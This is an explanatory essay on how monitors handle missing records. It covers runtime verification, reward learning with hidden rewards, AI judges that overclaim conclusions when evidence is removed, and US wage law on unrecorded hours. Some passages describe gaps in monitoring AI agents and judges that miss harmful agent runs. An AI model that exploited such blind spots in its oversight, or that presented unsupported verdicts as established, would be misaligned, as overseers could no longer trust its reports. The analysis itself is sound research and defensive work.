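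Every square starts with a prior probability of being occupied, often 0.5. Under Bayes' rule, an echo from a square raises that probability, and a pulse that passes through without an echo lowers it. If each reading is right 80% of the time, one clear reading lowers a square from 0.5 to 0.2, and a second lowers it to about 0.06. No pulse reaches the squares behind a cupboard, so they stay at 0.5 and the robot does not treat them as empty floor. A keyboard monitor built this way would leave a booked counselling session at the clinic's prior of 95%.

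The grid works because the robot's program uses a model of the sensor to calculate which squares each pulse could have reached, and updates only those squares. Hubstaff's activity score does not distinguish between work the software could have detected and work it could not.

A square's probability alone doesn't show whether the robot has scanned that square. A square with one clear reading and one echo is back at 0.5, the same as a square that no pulse has reached. A map that also counts the readings for each square distinguishes the two.

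### Checking a rule against an incomplete log

Runtime verification checks a running program against a rule by reading a trace, the record of the program's steps. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use three verdicts much like Bollig's: true if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the rule, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. (LTL is linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events.)

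One of Bauer and colleagues' rules is that nothing bad may happen before a program has run its start-up function. The verdict becomes permanently false if something bad happens first, and permanently true if the start-up function runs first. Until then, it is inconclusive. They argue that using only true and false would mislead a tester, who needs to know whether the program has satisfied the rule or could still break it.

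This kind of "inconclusive" verdict allows for an unknown future but still depends on the log so far being complete. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, point out that a standard monitor treats any fact missing from the trace as false. In their example, a rover inspecting barrels of nuclear waste must not abandon its mission unless there is gamma radiation. In a sample trace, the rover heads back to base at a step with no record of radiation, so the standard monitor reports a violation. But if the radiation sensor was down, the rover may have been right to leave.

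The same assumption can also favour the rover. Another rule holds if the rover ever inspects a barrel, finds no cut in it and moves on to the next. The standard monitor returns true for the sample trace because the trace records no cut in the first barrel. But the trace would look the same if the barrel had a cut and the camera had failed.

Ferrando and Malvone address this by giving each fact two symbols, one for "recorded as true" and one for "recorded as false". If neither appears at a step, the fact is unknown there. With the radiation reading unknown, the sample trace is consistent with the rover either obeying or breaking the rule, so the monitor should not report a violation.

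Researchers have applied similar ideas to other records. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* checks organisations' logs against privacy rules and marks each basic statement true, false or unknown. A statement may be unknown because it concerns what somebody believed, and a machine may need a person's help to decide that. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) handles a gap in the record by representing every sequence of events that could have filled it.

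This last approach is easy to follow by hand. Suppose the billing agent must run its tests before it releases the new code, and logging fails for ten minutes:

| Log | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit, tests, gap, release | True | The tests came before anything the gap could hide |
| Edit, release, gap | False | The release came before anything the gap could hide |
| Edit, gap, release | Unknown | The agent may have run the tests during the gap |
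| Edit, gap, tests, release | Unknown | The agent may have made an earlier release during the gap |
| Edit, agent still working | Inconclusive | The agent could still do either first |

A gap therefore doesn't always prevent a verdict. It depends on whether some way of filling the gap would change the answer.

Waiting will probably settle the verdict in the last row, but the two unknown verdicts need another record, such as the test server's files. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) warns that monitors usually fail to separate uncertainty about the future from other kinds. An operator who sees only "unknown" may keep waiting when only another record could settle the verdict.

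The other record may also arrive late. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) criticises earlier methods of handling incomplete logs because they did not address how to issue new verdicts as missing entries come in. If the test server's files arrive an hour after the release, the monitor should replace its unknown verdict with true or false.

### Rewards that an agent cannot see

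Reinforcement learning usually treats an agent's task as a Markov decision process. In each state, the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to another state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent sees every reward. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study a version in which a monitor stands between the agent and the reward. If the true reward is $r$, the agent observes $\hat{r}$, where

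$$\hat{r} = r \quad \text{or} \quad \hat{r} = \bot.$$

The symbol $\bot$ means "unobserved" and is not a number. The monitor can hide a reward but never falsifies one. It has its own states, such as on and off, and using it may carry a penalty. The agent's goal is to maximize its total true reward, minus any monitoring penalties, whether or not it sees the rewards. For example, the agent's job stays the same when the supervisor who gives the rewards goes home for the evening.

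In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) tested what happens if training replaces $\bot$ with zero. A simulated robot looks after eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid. It earns 1 point for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. At each step it can ask for monitoring, which reveals the reward but deducts 0.2 points. The best policy is to learn how to water and then stop asking for monitoring.

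| How training treats an unseen reward | What the robot learns |
|---|---|
| Counts it as zero | To ask for monitoring all the time |
| Ignores that step | To ask for monitoring when it waters |
| Estimates it from the rewards the robot has seen | To stop asking |

Watering a dry plant is worth 1 without monitoring and 0.8 with it. When training counts unseen rewards as zero, those values become 0 and 0.8, so the robot keeps using monitoring it no longer needs. Lang and colleagues' assistant had the same incentive to add a needless log.

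### Solvable and unsolvable cases

A monitored process is solvable if some policy is best under every set of rewards that fits what the agent could ever observe, and unsolvable otherwise. If the agent can find a way to see every reward, only one set fits, so the process is solvable. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call an unsolvable process hopeless if any policy could be the best, as in a task whose rewards are never visible.

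A common way of learning can fail even when the process is solvable. In this method, the agent assumes that anything it hasn't tried is excellent and then corrects itself. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent skips the button and takes the nearer coin. It sees no reward, so nothing corrects its high estimate, and it takes the same coin every time.

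For unsolvable cases, Kazemipour and colleagues give an agent three choices. Going right leads to a snake, and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which, however often it goes there. They recommend the minimax policy, which assumes the worst about every reward that the agent can never see:

$$\pi_{\text{minimax}} = \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{M_\downarrow}.$$

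Here $M_\downarrow$ is the same task with each of those rewards set to its lowest possible value, and $V^{\pi}$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns. So the agent goes up and takes the gold, even if the treasure chest is on the left.

The difficulty is that an agent who assumes the worst too early will never try the things it could have learned about. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with an exploration bonus), deals with this by giving episodes of training one of two purposes:

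1. A few episodes are for observing and the rest are for earning. In practice, the number of observing episodes grows with the logarithm of the total. With base 2, it would be about 10 of the first 1,000.
2. In an observing episode, the agent gets an incentive to try actions whose reward it has never seen. The incentive is an upper estimate of the chance that another try will reveal the reward. After $n$ failed tries, it equals $1 - e^{-\beta/n}$, where $\beta$ sets how cautious the estimate is. With $\beta = 3$, it is 26% after 10 tries and 3% after 100.
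3. In an earning episode, the agent uses the average reward it has seen for each action, plus a bonus that shrinks as it sees the reward more often. If it has never seen the reward, it uses the lowest possible value.

In tests by Kazemipour and colleagues, the algorithm did better than the previous best one on 43 of 48 tasks and about as well on the other five. In one task, the agent could see rewards only 5% of the time, even with the monitor on, and it could never see the rewards on some squares. It still learned to reach the goal and avoid those squares. When the agent was told in advance how the monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps on average.

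Learning still takes longer when rewards are hard to see. Kazemipour and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many steps the agent spends doing noticeably worse than the minimax policy. The limit is proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. All of this assumes a world small enough for the agent to count its visits to every state.

The task with hidden squares also favored pessimism. Each hidden reward was −10, the lowest value possible, so assuming the worst was correct. If the squares had held high rewards, the same policy would still have avoided them, and no amount of training would have revealed the mistake.

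An agent can also guess unseen rewards from similar ones. In another of Mohammedalamen and Bowling's tests, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. It learned to water plants there and watered the plants on the right just as well. This task is formally unsolvable, because the robot has no proof that plants on the right need water. But when the researchers put cacti on the right, with an unseen penalty for watering them, the robot watered the cacti about as often as it watered the plants.

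They then trained 500 reward models and chose a policy that did well even under the more pessimistic ones. With this policy, the robot watered the familiar plants slightly more than before and one unfamiliar kind about a fifth as often, although the original rate for that kind varied widely between runs.

### Separating the report from the decision

If a clinic used the minimax policy to schedule its staff, the software would assign everyone to notes. The value of counselling never appears in the monitor's record, so the policy would treat it as the lowest possible. The monitor would have correctly marked each session "unobserved", and the harm would come from the rule for acting on its report.

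For this reason, the report should keep $\bot$, and a separate step should decide how to handle it. If the monitor recorded −10 instead, nobody could later distinguish a session that went badly from one the monitor never saw, and the clinic could not change how it treats unseen sessions. There may be good reason for a rover near a reactor to treat an unseen barrel as the worst case, but an employer calculating wages has different duties. The next two sections consider who should bear the loss when the verdict is unknown.

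*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification* makes this separation in software. It combines verdicts on several aspects of an agent's behaviour, such as its location, and lists which aspects determined the result. A separate policy, which the operator can change, then decides whether to block the agent.

### What unknown hours do to a total

An employee is scheduled for 40 hours in a week. The monitor covers 28 of them and records activity in 25.2. Scoring the 12 uncovered hours as zero gives an activity rate of 63% (25.2/40), while counting only the covered hours gives 90% (25.2/28).

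The economist Charles Manski is known for asking what data can establish before anyone makes assumptions about the missing part. Here the monitor covered 70% of the hours, and the employee was active for 90% of those. If $x$ is the active share of the remaining hours, then

$$\text{active share of the week} = 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times x = 0.63 + 0.3x.$$

The record contains nothing about $x$, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The active share is therefore between 63% and 93%, provided the monitor was accurate during the hours it covered. Zero-scoring reports the active share as 63%, the lowest value in this range.

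The 90% figure is correct only if $x = 0.9$, meaning the employee was as active in the uncovered hours as in the others. That is a reasonable assumption if the monitoring server crashed at random times, but a poor one if the uncovered hours were client meetings, which may have been busier than the rest of the week, or if the employee switched the monitor off before going out.

Unlike a margin of error, these bounds would stay just as wide after a year of identical weeks, but other records would narrow them. If phone records show that the employee spent 8 of the 12 uncovered hours on calls with clients, the lower bound rises to 33.2 out of 40, or 83%.

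Bounds also show when a comparison has no answer. Suppose a colleague's monitor covers more of the week:

| | Employee | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled hours | 40 | 40 |
| Covered hours | 28 | 36 |
| Hours recorded as active | 25.2 | 28.8 |
| Zero-scoring | 63% | 72% |
| Covered hours only | 90% | 80% |
| Bounds | 63% to 93% | 72% to 82% |

The colleague ranks higher if uncovered hours count as zero, but the employee ranks higher if only covered hours count. The bounds overlap, so the record doesn't support either ranking. For a team total, a manager can add the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately, which gives between 54 and 70 active hours out of 80.

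A wide range can still settle some questions. Whatever happened in the uncovered hours, the employee met the target if it was 60% and missed it if it was 95%. The monitor needs to answer "unknown" only if the target is between 63% and 93%.

### When to abstain

A monitor that estimates probabilities needs a rule for when to give no answer. The usual rule goes back to C. K. Chow's work on machines that recognise printed characters. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) summarises it as abstaining whenever no answer's probability reaches a threshold.

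The threshold depends on costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs $w$ and abstaining costs $c$, perhaps because a person then has to look. If the best answer has probability $p$, giving it costs $(1-p)w$ on average. Abstaining is cheaper when

$$(1-p)w > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c}{w}.$$

If a wrong verdict costs $100 and a person's check costs $10, the monitor should abstain below 90%.

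Chow's rule does not detect a coverage gap. If the log never records tests but the agent ran them on 97 of its last 100 tasks, the rule returns "ran the tests" without any evidence from the current task. This may minimize expected loss, but readers of the verdict will probably think the monitor checked.

Confidence and coverage are therefore separate facts, and a monitor should report both:

| | Confident | Not confident |
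|---|---|---|
| The log covers the tests | It shows clear results | It is garbled |
| The log does not cover the tests | This agent nearly always runs them | Agents often skip them |

An AI judge's stated confidence may not be an accurate probability either. Xu gave a panel of three models the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted the claim for healthy people but contained a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel could have answered "conflicting", which was the correct label, but it answered "refuted" with 96% confidence.

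In Xu's test, the panel's average confidence was 90% when it wrongly picked a side in a conflict and 93% when it picked a side correctly. A confidence threshold can't separate two groups that are so close. The probabilities a model assigns to its own words were no better. In 279 replies from one test, the model never gave its chosen verdict a probability below 99.998%. Xu explains that the model writes its reasoning first, so it has already made its choice by the time it writes the verdict.

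### What AI judges do when evidence is missing

The most direct test is to remove the evidence behind a conclusion and see whether the judge still reaches it. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) applies this test to investigations of accidents and vehicle defects. An AI investigator requests items from a case file, then either closes the case with a cause or leaves it open. In one case, a small plane failed to climb and hit trees. A later test found one weak engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were missing. The official report left the cause undetermined, but an untrained model blamed the engine and closed the case.

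For 23 cases with a known cause, Bi and colleagues removed the items that supported the conclusion from one copy of the file. As a control, they removed the same number of other items from a second copy. An investigator that follows the evidence should close far fewer cases with the first copy than with the control.

| Investigator | Closed, other items removed | Closed, supporting items removed |
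|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, untrained | 93% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on example investigations | 52% | 26% |
| The same model after further training on whether to close | 77% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83% | 35% |

Two of the models barely reacted when the support for their conclusions disappeared. GPT-6 Sol reacted most, but the comparison favours it because Bi and colleagues defined the supporting items as those it had cited earlier. The results are imprecise, with only 23 cases, and a model may sometimes have found other sufficient evidence.

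A model that was good at finding causes could still claim more than the evidence supported. Gemini named the right cause in 84% of the 64 test cases, but 91% of its answers presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it. Without examples of open cases in its training, the trained model never left a case open.

Xu tested judges that could choose "not enough evidence" as a verdict. Four recent models checked 35 real claims for which that was the correct answer, and they picked a side on 9% to 29% of them. On a harder, artificial set, Claude Sonnet 5 picked a side on 42%. When Xu asked two of the judges, in a new conversation, about conflicting evidence on which they had picked a side, they recognised the conflict about two-thirds of the time. An operator could therefore ask the judge to describe the evidence and have separate software decide whether to allow a verdict.

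Missing evidence and conflicting evidence also require different fixes. Xu notes that fetching more evidence can fill a gap but does not help a judge that already has both sides and ignores one. A single "unknown" label would not show which fix is needed.

Monitors need more than the option to answer "unknown". When Xu's prompt only named the four possible verdicts, the judges picked a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. With detailed instructions and worked examples, this fell to between 21% and 48%. Setia and colleagues told their trajectory judge that it could not inspect the files or screens, and that it should say when the agent's account did not settle a question. The judge still missed most of the harmful browser runs.

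Software can enforce an "unknown" verdict when instructions don't. In *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026), a judge marks each requirement satisfied, violated or unknown and has to cite evidence from a list. If it answers "satisfied" or "violated" without a valid citation, the software changes the verdict to unknown. Any probability the judge places on an unrecognised answer also counts as unknown.

### The cost of too many unknowns

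Rules that replace a fact-checking judge's verdict with "not enough information" when it fails a check can discard correct verdicts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) examined such rules across ten judges and found that they removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as they produced one. In 27 cases, the rules discarded a verdict because it contradicted the judge's own reading of every passage. That reading would have given the right answer in 19 of those cases.

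Judging by the final verdicts alone, this looked like a judge that abstained too often. The researchers found the cause only by recording the verdict before and after applying the rules. They don't recommend removing the rules, which make it possible to trace a verdict to a passage and did no harm on claims from Wikipedia.

A confidence threshold also removes some right verdicts along with the wrong ones. Xu's panel of three judges picked a side on 113 of 285 claims and was right on 78. With a threshold of 90%, it picked a side on only 82 and was right on 65. The threshold prevented 18 wrong verdicts but lost 13 right ones. More than half the claims in this set had conflicting evidence, so there were many errors to prevent. In a more ordinary mix of claims, the threshold would probably have lost more right verdicts for each error it prevented.

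Bi and colleagues' results show the same trade-off between models. Of their 64 cases, 41 had no official cause and 23 did. The percentages they report come to roughly these numbers of errors:

| Investigator | Errors on 41 cases with no known cause | Errors on 23 cases with a known cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on examples | 3 | 13 |
| The same model after further training | 6 | 4 |
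| Guessing from which agency wrote the report | 5 | 5 |

Gemini and the first trained model made about the same number of errors in total. Which one is better depends on whether naming a false cause is worse than leaving a solvable case open. Further training reduced the total, but it also made the model less responsive to missing evidence. The last row shows why accuracy alone is a poor test of a monitor that can abstain. A rule that did not use the file was as accurate as the best model, because some agencies leave most of their cases undetermined.

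Training can also make a model abstain almost always. When Bi and colleagues added a reward for the quality of the written conclusion, the model soon closed only 17% of the cases it should have closed.

Each unknown verdict also takes up somebody's time. Sun and colleagues' judge abstained on 18% of runs on phone tasks. At that rate, 1,000 runs a day would produce 180 unknown verdicts, and if a person needed five minutes to review each one, the reviews would take 15 hours. People who face such a queue may start approving runs without looking, which turns unknown verdicts into passes.

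An unknown verdict is easier to resolve if it identifies the missing record. The model that Bi and colleagues trained on examples identified specific missing evidence in only 32% of the cases it left open, so a person would often have to work out what to look for. If 150 of the day's 180 unknown verdicts cited the same unlogged test server, an engineer could connect that server's log once and resolve most of them.

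## How wage law treats hours that were never recorded

A court hearing a claim for unpaid wages eventually has to name a sum, whereas a monitor can answer "unknown" and wait for another record. If the court refuses to estimate, it awards the worker nothing. American courts have had rules for this situation since 1946. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act, an employer still owes the wages when a record is missing, but the amount is harder to measure.

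### The pottery workers' minutes

The Mt. Clemens Pottery Company employed about 1,200 people at a Michigan plant a quarter of a mile long. Workers punched a time clock in the 14 minutes before their shift, walked to their benches, put on aprons, taped or greased their arms and got their equipment ready. The company paid them from the next quarter hour after they punched in to the last quarter hour before they punched out. The Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946) describes a worker who punched in at 6:46 and out at 12:14, then in at 12:46 and out at 4:14. The clock showed 8 hours and 56 minutes, and the company paid for 8 hours.

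Seven employees and their union sued for the missing 56 minutes a day. They lost that part of the claim because the clock recorded when people came in, not when they began to work. Around 200 workers shared each clock and only about 25 could punch in per minute, so the first in line had at least eight more minutes on the card than the last. Some workers also stopped to chat on the way to their benches. The Court held that clock records can measure hours worked only when they accurately reflect the period worked.

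The workers did prove that they had to walk to their benches and prepare. But nobody had timed them. Most estimates of the walk ranged from 30 seconds to three minutes, with some as high as eight, and the preparation supposedly took three or four minutes at most. A federal appeals court had dismissed the case because an estimated average did not show how much extra time the employees had worked. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and set out a different procedure:

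1. The employer has a legal duty to keep records of wages and hours. If those records are accurate, workers can use them to prove a claim.
2. If the records are inaccurate or inadequate, a worker must prove that they did work for which the employer did not properly pay.
3. The worker must also produce enough evidence to show the amount of that work "as a matter of just and reasonable inference".
4. The employer can respond with evidence of the precise amount, or with evidence that the worker's inference is unreasonable.
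5. If the employer does neither, the court may award damages that are only approximate.

Justice Murphy, writing for the Supreme Court, reasoned that the employer has the duty to keep records and is in the best position to know what work took place. Workers rarely keep their own records, and those they do keep are often unreliable. If a missing record defeated a worker's wage claim, employers could benefit from keeping bad records by getting work without paying for it. Murphy applied the same reasoning even to an employer that honestly believed an activity was not work, because that employer had still benefited from it.

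A worker must first prove that they did unpaid work, and the lenient standard then applies to the amount. Courts usually refuse to award speculative damages, but Murphy limited that principle to cases where the harm itself is uncertain, rather than only its extent.

Suppose a clinic pays a counsellor by the hour, but only for time when software detects typing. Clients' signatures at reception show that 20 sessions took place last week, and a colleague testifies that sessions usually last 50 minutes. This evidence supports an inference that the counsellor worked 16 hours and 40 minutes. The clinic could respond with door records showing that four clients left after ten minutes, which would reduce the total to 14 hours. The software's activity log would be a poor response, because it would show no typing however long the sessions lasted.

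Justice Burton, in a dissent that Justice Frankfurter joined, disputed that the employer is better placed to know. He argued that workers know best how long they spend greasing their arms, and that an employer would find it very hard to record this for each of them. He thought it unfair to penalise a company "for failure to do a futile thing" and preferred to cover such minutes in the rate of pay. His objection is now weaker for work on a computer, which software can time to the second, but it is still reasonable for work done in conversation or in somebody's head.

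Congress soon cut back part of the ruling with the Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947, which excluded most walking to the place of work and preliminary activities that are not integral and indispensable to the job. The rule about proof survived, and it matters most when a large group of workers has the same gap in its records.

### Timing a sample of meatpackers

Tyson Foods required workers at its pork-processing plant in Storm Lake, Iowa, to wear protective and sanitary gear. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, which supported the workers, explains that Tyson paid them by "gang time", from when the first hog of the day reached a workstation until the last one left. Tyson paid some workers for a few extra minutes a day to cover part of the time they spent on gear and walking, but it never recorded how long those activities took. In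 2001, the Labor Department had told meatpacking companies to record the actual time instead of relying on such estimates.

At trial, the workers relied on testimony, video and a study by an industrial-engineering expert. From 744 videotaped observations, the expert estimated that gear and related activities took an average of 18 minutes a day on the processing floor and 21.25 minutes on the slaughter floor. A second expert added these averages to Tyson's time sheets. For example, ignoring any extra minutes Tyson had already paid, a processing worker with 39 recorded hours over five days would reach 40.5 and have half an hour of overtime, while one with 38 would reach 39.5 and have none.

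By this method, all but 212 of the 3,344 class members had worked more than 40 hours in at least one week, according to LexBlog's *FLSA and Mt. Clemens after Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). The workers asked for about $6.7 million. The jury decided that Tyson owed pay for putting on and taking off gear before and after shifts but not during meal breaks, and awarded about $2.9 million. A later award of additional damages brought the total to $5.8 million, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Supreme Court Approves Use of Statistical Evidence*.

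Tyson appealed, and in 2016 the Supreme Court upheld the award by six votes to two. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that if each employee had sued alone, each would probably have had to use the same study, because Tyson had no records of the time. If a jury could reasonably rely on the study in one person's case, the workers could also rely on it together. Kennedy noted that they worked in the same plant, did similar work and came under the same pay policy.

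LexBlog quotes the Court's warning that sample evidence cannot support a just and reasonable inference if it is "statistically inadequate or based on implausible assumptions". Tyson had not challenged the experts' methods under the usual rules for admitting expert testimony, so the Court did not have to decide how good a study must be.

In an earlier case, Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), about 1.5 million women alleged sex discrimination. The Court would not let them apply the share of valid claims in a sample to everyone else, as Zhang (2016) explains in *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo*. Wal-Mart's managers had made separate decisions about pay and promotion, so a woman who sued alone could not have used what happened to others to prove her case. Tyson's workers could each use the study because they all had to put on gear before the line started.

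### What an average can get wrong

Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Alito, dissented, arguing that the majority had treated an individual question as if it had one answer for everybody. Constangy, a law firm, reports that the workers held more than 420 production jobs, with different gear for different jobs. JD Supra reports that the expert's own study found significant variation within each department. Tyson argued that some workers took less time than it had already paid for, and that others would have worked less than 40 hours a week even with the extra minutes.

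This objection is serious because in an overtime case it is harder to separate whether somebody did unpaid work from how much they did. Every worker in the class put on gear, but a worker had an overtime claim only if their week, with the extra minutes included, exceeded 40 hours. For somebody near that limit, the estimate decides whether Tyson owed anything. Tyson therefore wanted each worker to prove some unpaid overtime before relying on any estimate.

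The table shows how averaging affects two workers who each have 38 hours and 40 minutes of recorded time in a five-day week:

| | Minutes on gear per day | Actual overtime in the week | Overtime using the 18-minute average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast worker | 10 | 0 | 10 minutes |
| Slow worker | 26 | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Both | 36 | 50 minutes | 20 minutes |

The fast worker gets money they did not earn, and the slow worker loses most of theirs. But the employer pays less in total than it owes, because the average lets one worker's shortfall below 40 hours cancel part of another's overtime. Among workers with the same recorded hours and pay rate, a correct average can lower the total but never raise it. Averaging in this kind of case is therefore more unfair between workers than to the employer. If the average itself is too high, the employer can challenge it with its own study.

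In *Litigation Matters*, Trask gives an example of what critics of statistical proof fear. Suppose an expert shows a 50.1% chance that bias against women influenced any given personnel decision at a company. If that were enough to prove a claim, all 1,000 women the company had passed over could win, although 499 of them had no valid claim. This resembles the puzzle about the blue and red buses, because the same figure applies to every woman whatever happened to her. The Tyson study was more closely tied to each worker, because Tyson required all of them to wear gear and its time sheets showed each person's other hours.

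The single award left a further problem, which concerned Chief Justice Roberts even though he voted with the majority. The jury gave less than half of what the workers had requested without saying how many minutes it had accepted. If it believed that gear took 18 minutes a day, a worker with 39 recorded hours had half an hour of overtime. If it believed 10 minutes, that worker had none and should not share in the award. National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Finds Representative Statistically-Valid Evidence Supports Wage-Hour Class Certification* notes that the decision left this problem unsolved. Tyson was partly responsible for it. According to Zhang, Tyson had proposed the form on which the jury gave only a total, and Trask adds that the company had refused a separate proceeding on damages.

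Thomas also worried that, because employers often don't know in advance which activities a court will count as work, they would have to record anything that might lead to a lawsuit or else face evidence based on averages. This gives companies a reason to record more. But a company that can identify a required task, as Tyson could, may be able to time that task without watching everything else its workers do.

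### Six witnesses for 53 workers

Workers can also establish hours without a statistical study. Willett (2021), writing for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld an award in *United States Department of Labor v. Five Star Automatic Fire Protection*. The 53 construction workers at Five Star, a fire sprinkler installer, recorded by hand their total hours at each place they worked each day, but not when they started or finished.

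The official day ran from 7:00 to 3:30. Six former employees testified that their lead supervisor required them to arrive by 6:45 to load materials onto trucks. They left the jobsite at 3:30, and someone then had to drive the truck back to the company's shop. The supervisor either told workers not to record this time or said that the company would not pay for it.

A Labor Department investigator, Sandra Alba, estimated that everyone worked 15 unpaid minutes each morning and that foremen, who usually drove, worked another 30 each afternoon. Over a five-day week, that comes to 1 hour and 15 minutes for a laborer and 3 hours and 45 minutes for a foreman. Alba left out four weeks a year for holidays and any day a worker spent entirely at the shop or at the company president's ranch. The trial court awarded $121,687.37 in back wages and an equal amount in additional damages.

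Five Star objected that its workers' schedules varied. Witnesses said they had spent between 2.5% and 30% of their time on night shifts, and Five Star claimed that those shifts involved no loading before work and no driving afterwards. If so, a laborer who worked nights 30% of the time would have done about 42 extra hours over 48 weeks, not the 60 that Alba's method gives. To prove such differences, the company's president made a chart from memory of who had worked where. The court found the chart unreliable because the timesheets lacked the information needed to check it.

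Five Star also argued that its records were adequate because nobody had explained what adequate records should look like. Willett replied that the question was whether the records let workers show their unpaid overtime. A neat timesheet can fail that test if it has no place to enter the missing work. The same reasoning suggests that an employer could not defend a gap in an activity log by citing the log's detail.

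The evidence was statistically much weaker than in the Tyson case. The six witnesses were not a random sample and made up 11% of the workforce. Willett called the sample "arguably small" but noted that Five Star had cited no authority that it was too small. It helped that the witnesses described a rule that everybody had to arrive by 6:45, and that they had seen their colleagues doing the same work. Six people can establish a shared rule more reliably than they can establish how long 53 people take to change their clothes.

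A missing record can also hurt an employer that claims it recorded too many hours. The Department of Labor's *Response Brief for the Secretary of Labor* (2020) describes a case against Timberline South, a Michigan logging company that recorded many workers' hours but paid no overtime. Timberline said the recorded hours included commuting and meal breaks, which it did not have to pay for. It had no record of either, and its manager didn't know whether workers stopped for lunch or for how long. The trial court calculated overtime from the recorded hours without deducting the alleged breaks.

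### Estimates on the payroll

Courts accept estimates of unrecorded hours, but that does not necessarily mean an employer can pay an estimate from the start. East Penn, a manufacturer of lead-acid batteries, required its workers to change into uniforms before their shifts and shower afterwards to avoid carrying lead home. It paid for five minutes of each, and later ten for the shower, without measuring how long workers took. These estimates came from what the trial court called "management's collective anecdotal surmising".

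The Third Circuit, whose territory includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, ruled in December 2024 that the law requires pay for the time workers actually spend, not the time an employer considers reasonable. A jury had awarded 11,780 East Penn workers $22.25 million for a nine-year period, or about $1,900 each. In September 2025, the Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court not to hear East Penn's appeal. Its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* argued that courts may use reasonable estimates to remedy an employer's failure to keep records, but that an employer cannot meet its obligations by paying estimates, because the duty to record hours would then have little purpose.

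None of these cases concerned an AI activity score, so applying them to one requires some inference. Mt. Clemens is the closest comparison, because the Court rejected a precise machine record that measured something other than work. The time clock counted minutes people spent chatting, while an activity score can omit hours of counselling. If a score does not accurately reflect the period worked, neither an employer nor a worker whose jammed key inflated it should be able to treat it as the final measure of hours, though both could still use it as evidence. Software that fills a gap with a worker's usual hours has the same weakness as East Penn's five minutes, unless somebody corrects the estimate when the actual time differs.

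### When the employer did not know

Automatic meal deductions are also estimates, but an employer can win a case about them if it gives workers a good way to correct mistakes. Justia's *White v. Baptist Mem'l Health Care Corp* (2012) summarises the case of an emergency nurse whose hospital deducted an unpaid meal break from each shift. Nurses had no scheduled break and ate when work allowed. If work interrupted or prevented a break, they were supposed to record this in an "exception log", and the hospital would pay them for the time.

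In *White v. Baptist Mem'l Health Care Corp* (2012), White knew about the log and had used it, and the hospital fixed payroll errors immediately when she reported them. But she stopped reporting missed breaks because she thought it would be "an uphill battle". The Sixth Circuit ruled for the hospital. According to Littler, a law firm, the rule is that an employer with a reasonable process for reporting work during unpaid breaks is not liable if the worker fails to use it.

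The ruling depended on what the hospital had reason to know, not on whether White had taken her breaks. According to Cardman's *Having a Process to Report Unpaid Working Time Shielded an Employer*, White had told her supervisors and the human resources department that she missed breaks, but not that she went unpaid for them. This makes the rule harder on workers than it first appears, because an employer that knows someone worked through lunch could check its own payroll to see whether it paid for that time.

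There is still a good argument for the rule. An employer cannot pay for work it has no reasonable way of discovering, and often the only person who knows about the work is the worker, who can easily report it. *Employee's Role in Timekeeping Emphasized in New Sixth Circuit Opinion* (National Law Review, 2013) quotes the court as saying that an employee "cannot undermine his employer's efforts to comply" by deliberately leaving out hours. Without a rule like this, a worker could stay silent for years and then present an estimate that nobody could check.

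The Seventh Circuit reached a similar result in Allen v. City of Chicago (2017). Police officers had worked on their department BlackBerrys while off duty, and the city paid for this work when they submitted slips. Many officers didn't submit them, and the appeals court upheld a finding that the city neither knew nor had reason to know that they were working without pay.

This defence fails if the employer discourages people from using the procedure. Five Star's manual required workers to record all their time, but they followed their supervisor's instructions instead. Willett relied on a 1973 Fifth Circuit case, Brennan v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation, about staff who collected overdue car loans. Senior managers encouraged accurate timesheets, while the immediate supervisor pressured staff to leave out overtime. The court held that the company could not claim ignorance when some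 of its managers had "squelched truthful responses".

A form for adding manual time therefore protects an employer only if workers can use it freely. Customer Connexx's practice of reprimanding people who asked for too many corrections would count against the company. A rule requiring a manager's approval to claim an hour of reading might also count against an employer if managers routinely refuse.

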